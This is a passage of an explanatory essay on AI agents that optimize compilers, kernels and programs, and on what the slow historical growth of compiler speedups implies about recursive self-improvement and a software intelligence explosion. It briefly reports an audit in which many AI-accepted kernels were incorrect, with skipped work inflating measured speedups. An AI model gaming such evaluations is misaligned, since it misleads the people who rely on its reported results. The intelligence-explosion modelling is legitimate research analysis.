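All three models still did better with Lean. One likely reason is that Astra fully built 106 variants of the Lean compiler, compared with 40 of the Rocq one, while processing a similar amount of text. But each model had only one attempt per version, and some test inputs differed between versions for Astra and DeepSeek, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from Lean itself.

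The agents also measured their progress on the same programs used for the final results. Wang and colleagues inspected Astra's and DeepSeek's compilers and found no rules that recognized a particular benchmark. Some rules were narrow, though, such as Astra's conditions for unrolling loops with divisions, and the gains on other programs could be smaller. The improved Lean compiler also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program, mostly because the Lean version was already slow before Astra changed it.

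An 8.9% cut in running time is a speedup of 1.10. A mature compiler would take three to nine years to improve that much, but CompCert had a lot of room to improve. The next table compares Astra's Lean compiler with GCC 15.2, again relative to the original CompCert. The SPEC average weights each input equally.

| Programs | Inputs | GCC 15.2 | Astra's compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small programs | 29 | 0.796 | 0.883 |
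| LBM (fluid simulation) | 2 | 0.651 | 0.967 |
| Neutron (particle transport) | 4 | 0.457 | 0.964 |
| TeaLeaf (heat conduction) | 1 | 0.629 | 0.893 |
| NAB (molecular modelling) | 1 | 0.656 | 0.898 |
| Zstd (compression) | 1 | 0.722 | 0.831 |
| SQLite (database) | 1 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Average of the SPEC inputs | 10 | 0.594 | 0.931 |

Astra's compiler closed a little over half the gap to GCC on the small programs but only about a sixth of it on the SPEC inputs, where GCC's code would still take 36% less time. On SQLite, Astra's version was about 9% faster than GCC's. But GCC's version was run only once, on one input, so this is weak evidence that the agent overtook GCC anywhere.

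Most of the gain therefore came from techniques that GCC has used for many years. The larger change is in how much effort it takes to add optimizations. An agent designed, wrote and proved several of them correct in a day of active work, in a compiler where the proofs had required a lot of labor.

### Agents and LLVM's missed optimizations

A mature compiler is a harder test, because people have already made the easy improvements. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 19 small rewrites that users had reported missing from LLVM and developers had later added. They gave the agents the original reports and the code from before each fix, then compared the agents' changes with the developers'.

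They also modified the developers' own test cases to produce up to 1,000 new ones per task. A change counted as valid if it never altered a program's behaviour and never made the code slower, according to a tool that estimates processor cycles. To match the human change, it also had to do at least as well in every test. Each agent tried each task three times.

| Model | Valid in at least one try | Matched the human in at least one try | Share of all tries that matched |
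|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 37% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 42% | 28% |
| GPT 5.4 | 79% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 68% | 26% | 19% |

The most common failure was a rule that was too narrow. In one report, a user pointed out that the lowest bit of 4 shifted right by `x` is 1 only when `x` is 2, so LLVM could replace the shift with a comparison. The human developer wrote one rule that covered every power of two, and another for numbers such as 15, whose lowest bit after the shift is 1 whenever `x` is less than 4. One of the agents covered the powers of two but missed numbers like 15. Souper also left this step, generalizing from an example, to other tools.

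Nine of the 19 human changes also made some of the test cases slower, by the tool's estimate. Gemini 3 Flash improved 3.7% of the test cases where the human change had made no improvement. In another task, agents applied a new rule before an older one and got better code than the developer had. Xu and colleagues submitted a change to LLVM based on this, and LLVM's developers accepted it.

These results probably understate what agents can do now, because all four models are older than GPT-6. They also don't measure the speed of whole programs. Each rewrite affects only a few instructions in programs that contain its pattern, and even a perfect score would add just 19 rules to a compiler that already has thousands of lines of them.

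### Agents that choose compiler passes

Programmers can also speed up a program by changing which optimization passes the compiler runs, and in what order. Conventional tuning programs do this by trial and error. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead had a language model read LLVM's intermediate code and the compiler's notes on optimizations it had rejected. For three rounds, the model proposed a new sequence of passes, and the system timed the result and reported back to the model.

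The system's average speedup over -O3 was 1.043x on an Intel desktop processor and 1.117x on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with an Arm processor. In a sorting program, for example, a short routine for sorting the last few items ran very often, so the model had the compiler both inline and unroll it, while the usual settings only inlined it.

A safety rule raised those averages by returning to -O3 whenever a new sequence measured slower. The rule is sensible in practice, but it also favors timings that were fast by chance. Li and colleagues also published results without the rule for 31 general-purpose programs, alongside results for OpenTuner, a conventional tuner.

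| Method | Tries | Speedup, Intel | Speedup, Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3 | 1.040 | 1.109 |
| OpenTuner | 3 | 0.991 | 1.079 |
| OpenTuner | 500 | 1.057 | 1.126 |

The language model got most of the gain with far fewer trial runs, but a longer conventional search still did better on average. The gains are also specific to one program on one machine, since the optimization sequences chosen for Intel and Arm differed.

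### Models that rewrite programs

Knuth's group found that compilers miss many optimizations because they lack facts that the programmer has to supply. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could supply those facts instead. The researchers gave five models C and C++ programs along with material such as documentation, tests and the code that called the programs. From this material, a model might discover that two lists never overlap in memory, that a list is always sorted, or that a complicated loop just computes running totals. It then had one attempt, without feedback, to rewrite the program to use that fact.

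The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the program correctly in 94.8% of its answers. In 83.3% of them, the program also ran at least 5% faster than the best of several ordinary optimized builds, including some with link-time and profile-guided optimization. These rates are high partly because the researchers included only programs with a known improvement of at least 5%, so they are weak evidence of how often such opportunities occur.

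The size of the gain also depended on where the programs came from. The models' median speedups ranged from 1.95 to 7.29 on the 100 programs written for the test, but only from 1.04 to 1.29 on the 20 cases from real scientific software. Programs written to contain one hidden inefficiency have more to gain than software whose developers already cared about speed.

Jiang and colleagues checked the rewrites with tests, which can miss errors. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, required a proof in Lean that the new code gives the same result as the old for every input. GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 of 189 short functions. The average speedup over all 189 was 1.85×, but the median was only 1.12×, because a few functions sped up far more than the rest.

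One of these functions finds the longest rising sequence that can remain after deleting numbers from a list. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, so it goes through 2^n combinations for a rising list of n numbers. The new version stores intermediate results in a table, so its steps grow only in proportion to n², and it ran more than 4,000 times as fast in the test. A compiler would be allowed to make this change because it never alters the answer, but ordinary compilers have no way of finding it.

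Whole applications gained much less. Ye and colleagues translated existing programs into Lean and had agents optimize 17 of them. The 92 functions that the agents rewrote became 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications became only 1.12 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that is the result one would expect if the rewritten functions had taken up about 23% of the running time:

1 / (0.77 + 0.23/1.86) = 1.12

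Even after optimization, the translated applications took nearly seven times as long to run as the originals in C, C++, Go and Rust. Some of the agents' improvements may only have removed inefficiencies that the translation had introduced.

### AI-written kernels

Training an AI model consists largely of running a few small programs, called kernels, an enormous number of times on graphics processors or similar chips. One kernel might multiply matrices, and another might combine several simpler steps. Engineers have usually written the most important kernels by hand, so an AI system that improves one is rewriting a program rather than improving a compiler, though everyone who uses the library containing that kernel can benefit.

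A common method follows AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. As *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes it, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and an archive keeps versions for later rounds to build on. *Kernel-Smith* applies this method to kernels, showing the model both the fastest versions so far and some unusual ones so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach. The model also gets error messages and timings along with each score.

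Meta already uses kernels written this way. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that its AI-written kernels for training and running advertising models were 1.2 to 17 times as fast as versions from PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning. The largest speedups are due more to the slow baseline than to the AI system, because a general-purpose library can be very slow on an unusual task or chip. *KernelEvolve* describes its kernels only as competitive with those that experts had written by hand.

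*FastKernels* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing agents' work with the expert-written kernels that production software already uses. It also checks whether kernels that are faster on their own still help when they run together. The agents in that test spent 6,900 hours on 132 tasks, which is a lot of time to make up through small speedups.

Automatic optimization can also produce incorrect code. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the kernels that one such system had accepted. Errors can inflate measured speedups, because a kernel that skips part of the work can look very fast.

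The effect on a whole training run depends on how much of the run's time the kernel takes. If a kernel accounts for 5% of the time and becomes 1.25 times as fast, the run takes 1% less time. On a $100 million run, that would save $1 million. A 17-fold speedup of the same kernel would save 4.7% of the time, and no improvement to it could save more than 5%.

The saving in engineers' time may be larger. According to *KernelEvolve*, developing a kernel now takes hours instead of weeks, even for Meta's own chips, which the language models' training data did not cover. New chips usually have few hand-tuned libraries, so software for them has the most to gain.

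## What the record implies about software that improves software

Developers often compile an optimizing compiler with itself, so better optimization can speed up the compiler as well as other programs, including the tests its developers run. This creates a feedback loop, because faster programs help people do more compiler research, which makes programs faster still. Yet compiled C and C++ programs have sped up by only about 1% to 3% a year since 2003. The yearly speedup alone doesn't show how fast the research effort grew or how much the faster programs helped the researchers. Without knowing both, we can't infer that software which improves software has low returns, or that AI systems doing AI research will also progress slowly.

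### Compiling the compiler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, discussed self-optimizing compilers in *Recursion, Magic* (2008). A compiler must not change what a program does, so a compiler that has compiled itself makes the same optimizations as before, only faster, and compiling it again gains nothing.

The exception is a compiler that searches for optimizations until it runs out of time. A faster version gets through more of the search. Yudkowsky supposed that the first round makes the compiler 20% faster and, unrealistically, that the gain is proportional to the amount of searching. The second round then brings the total gain to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and it never passes 25%:

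1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before. The compiler could improve without limit only if these gains shrank more slowly.

Yudkowsky argues that compilers are the wrong example for AI, because their improvements to themselves don't make them better at finding improvements. He does not conclude that AI would have low returns. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to improving its own ability to improve. It used rules of thumb to design computer chips and fleets for a war game, and some of its rules could change other rules, including the ones that made the changes. It became champion of the war game without having played a human before. But its changes to itself led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped by pruning its rules.

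Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) reports that attempts to build an AI system that improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". This history is weak evidence about current systems, because they can do research tasks that no program of that period could attempt.

In another 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky claimed that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, and almost never progress at a human pace. Compilers seem to be a counterexample, since they have made slow and fairly steady gains for decades. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the economist Robin Hanson made the related objection that several factors can each encourage the next in a loop without growth speeding up. A simple model shows how these views fit together.

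### A model of the feedback

Let g be the yearly growth of program speed and h the yearly growth of human research effort on compilers. Let f measure how strongly faster programs raise research output, so that f = 0.2 means that 1% faster programs raise it by 0.2%. The effective research input then grows at h + f × g. Multiplying this by r, the returns to research, gives the growth of speed:

g = r × (h + f × g)

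Solving for g gives

g = r × h / (1 − r × f)

The formula describes steady growth and treats r and f as constants.

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 0.8, f = 0.2 and h = 5% a year. Without feedback, speed would grow by 4% a year. That 4% raises research output by another 0.8%, which adds 0.64 percentage points to the growth of speed. The next round adds 0.10 points, and with all later rounds included, the total comes to 4.8%. This is the same kind of series as Yudkowsky's, with r × f = 0.16 in place of 0.2.

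The table shows the growth of speed for other values of r and f, still with human effort growing by 5% a year.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| r = 0.8 | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 11% | 20% |
| r = 1.2 | 6.0% | 7.9% | 15% | 150% | Runaway |

Growth runs away only as r × f approaches 1. Above 1, it accelerates even if human effort stays constant. Below 1, growth depends on people adding more effort, and if they stop adding more (h = 0), progress slows towards zero. In this model, Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds for a process that gets no increase in human effort. Compilers could improve steadily because human effort on compiler research kept growing.

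For a compiler developer, f is roughly the share of working time spent waiting for programs to run. If compilations and tests take up 20% of working time, making them 1% faster saves 0.2% of it. Once they run twice as fast, waiting takes up only 11%, so f falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Compiler developers have also used up much of the gain by having compilers do more work, as LLVM's longer compile times showed, so 0.2 is probably too high for compilers.

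Chip design has a similar loop, since engineers use computers to design faster computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had only computers from 1998, then ten years old. Yudkowsky doubted it would slow much. A former Intel employee called Jed disagreed in the comments, estimating that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But developing a manufacturing process takes many physical experiments, and most of those would be no faster. So f can be high for one part of a research process and much lower for the whole.

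### Returns to compiler research

The model can also be turned around to estimate r from the measured growth of speed:

r = g / (h + f × g)

No published figures for h seem to exist, so the table gives r for several possible growth rates, with f = 0.2.

| Growth of human effort | Speed grows 1% a year | 2% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.88 |
| 2% a year | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
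| 5% a year | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| 10% a year | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The same slow speedup could thus come from poor returns to a fast-growing effort or from good returns to an effort that hardly grew.

Counting all the work ever done on compilers gives a rough upper limit on r, the number of doublings of program speed per doubling of total work. If the number of researchers had been constant since IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957, total work would have grown from 46 years' worth in 2003 to 67 in 2024, a factor of 1.46. At 1% to 3% a year, program speed grew by a factor of 1.23 to 1.86 over the same period, so r would be between 0.6 and 1.7. The field almost certainly grew, which would mean that total work increased by more and r is lower.

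In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that US employment in programming grew about 12-fold from 1970 to 2014 and the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold. Both are close to 7% a year. If compiler research grew as quickly as the wider profession, r is only 0.1 to 0.4. So r for compilers seems most likely to be below 1, but the evidence doesn't rule out a higher value.

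### How AI research differs

An AI researcher has much more freedom than a compiler and can change a model's design, training data and learning method, as long as the result is better. The comparison of solvers for planning problems showed how much such freedom helps, since better algorithms sped up the solvers far more than better compilers could have.

AI systems can also do far more of the research themselves. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) compare this with earlier loops, such as the one between chips and chip-design tools, and argue that AI may differ in how much it contributes to its successor. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level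 supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, ending in August 2026. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, which is only a rough guide to f, because quickly written code may still have to wait for a slow experiment.

High returns alone don't produce runaway growth. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Hardware progress still needed more and more researchers, because computers did only part of the work of designing and making their successors.

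AI agents can now do compiler research. One made the verified compiler CompCert noticeably better in a day of active work. This didn't make the agent better at research, apart from any small benefit of faster software. In the model, such agents mainly add research effort (h) rather than strengthen feedback (f). How much they can achieve depends on r. If they did nine times as much compiler research as people have ever done, total work would rise tenfold and program speed would rise by a factor of 10^r, which is 2.5 at r = 0.4 and 16 at r = 1.2, provided that much speedup remains to be found.

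### Where AI research resembles compiler work

Some AI research resembles compiler optimization, especially work on kernels. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. AI may help most with this kind of work, because a timing run quickly shows whether a change worked, while testing a new model design takes much longer and costs more.

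When AI helps with some parts of training more than others, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If training has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, then by Amdahl's law training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even a thousandfold gain in that one process would make the whole just under twice as efficient. Progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls, unless AI starts improving the other process too.

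*Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar case against runaway progress. It says language models are already useful for local tasks such as reducing a model's prediction error, but argues that the research they can automate is too narrow, and predicts that the complexity of building leading models will offset much of the gain. The compiler record supports this argument for local tasks. Compiler developers had good tests, experiments that were easy to run and a clear measure of success, and still progressed slowly once they had the main techniques. The record is much weaker evidence about whether AI can find the next important model design, a task no compiler attempts.

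### How fast AI training has improved

Researchers usually measure progress in AI algorithms by how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also describes the reverse measure, how much ability improves when computing power stays fixed. The first measure is easier to compare with compiler speedups, because halving the computation needed for a result is like doubling a program's speed.

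The estimates in the table come from Eth and Davidson and from Cunningham and colleagues, who collected them from several research groups.

| What improved | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training for image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Training to the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model), 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 9 months |
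| Initial training of language models, small scale | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Initial training of language models, largest scale | 2.5× | 9 months |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 7 months |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 4 months |
| Compiled C and C++ programs, for comparison | 1.01–1.03× | 23–70 years |

Even the slowest of these rates doubles efficiency in under two years. The estimate for language models from 2012 to 2023 is uncertain (the 95% interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months), but no plausible error would bring it near the rate for compilers. Software research can evidently progress very quickly when researchers are free to change the algorithm.

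However, much of this progress seems to depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested many improvements on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times as efficient at a budget of about 10^15 operations, whereas an earlier estimate had put the gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. At 10^16 operations, they calculate that ten years of algorithmic progress may have made training only 20 times as efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give.

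They found that two changes account for most of the larger gains. At the training budgets of 2023, 72% of the gain, measured in doublings, came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, with Transformers, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as budgets grow, so some apparent progress in algorithms may have needed growing computing power. A few large discoveries can also make an average yearly rate misleading, much as they did for the algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied.

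### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI did all the research on AI software while hardware stayed fixed. Every doubling of efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers the hardware could run. In the model this means f = 1 with no growth in human effort, so the outcome depends on r, which they define as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research done on it.

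The illustration starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, or one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (3× each time) | Months | Papers needed (1.5× each time) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
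| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With the tripling, r is 0.63, so progress slows. With the smaller increase, r is 1.7, so progress speeds up. It would reach infinity after eight months if this continued, but it can't, because a fixed amount of hardware can only do so much.

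Slowing progress can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as capable in a little under a year. Low returns would not guarantee a slow start, because AI research already moves quickly and automation would add many researchers at once.

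To estimate r, Eth and Davidson mostly rely on work by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

The figure for image recognition has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The 4 for algorithms in general is especially uncertain. It comes from dividing Sherry and Thompson's median improvement of 28% a year by the 7% growth in programming jobs and degrees. But the 28% is for problems with a billion items, and their medians for a million and a thousand items would give 2.1 and 0.9. Also, few programmers do research on algorithms, so 7% may be far from the true growth in research effort.

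Eth and Davidson raise their overall estimate of r to between 1 and 4 because these studies miss new abilities and improvements made after a model's initial training. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

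### Computing power, time and missing data

Most of these estimates count researchers as the only input, but AI research also uses a great deal of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average over all inputs, weighted by how much labs spend on each. They cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, that the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the remaining two thirds went to experiments and grew as fast as the stock of chips, research effort roughly tripled every year. The estimates of algorithmic progress then give these returns:

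| Algorithmic progress per year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.8 |
| 3× | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | 1.1 |
| 10× | 2.1 |

By this rough calculation, AI software has improved dozens of times as fast as compilers, but its returns to effort are not clearly higher than those of a compiler field that had hardly grown. Much of the difference in speed may come from effort growing enormously faster in AI.

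Fixed hardware could also lower r, since researchers would no longer have growing computing power to help them find better algorithms. Eth and Davidson reduce their estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason. They don't expect progress to stop completely, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion.

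The time each cycle of the loop takes also limits the speed of improvement. The largest training runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that researchers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. For example, a 30-fold gain could allow a run that takes a third of the time and gives a model ten times the effective training. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycle time shrinks quickly towards zero, which seems very unlikely. But a loop that always took three months could still produce growth faster than any exponential, so Ord's result does not rule out a dangerous acceleration.

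In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Both figures are the judgments of two people using a model with uncertain inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and the figure has been rising. Their condition has the same form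 as r × f > 1, so 9% corresponds to an r × f of about 0.6. At a constant 0.6, feedback would eventually multiply growth from other sources by 2.5, compared with 1.2 in the compiler example.

An estimate that close to the threshold could easily be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Some of the missing evidence is in the labs' own accounts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend running AI systems to do research, the input that would grow fastest if those systems took over the work.
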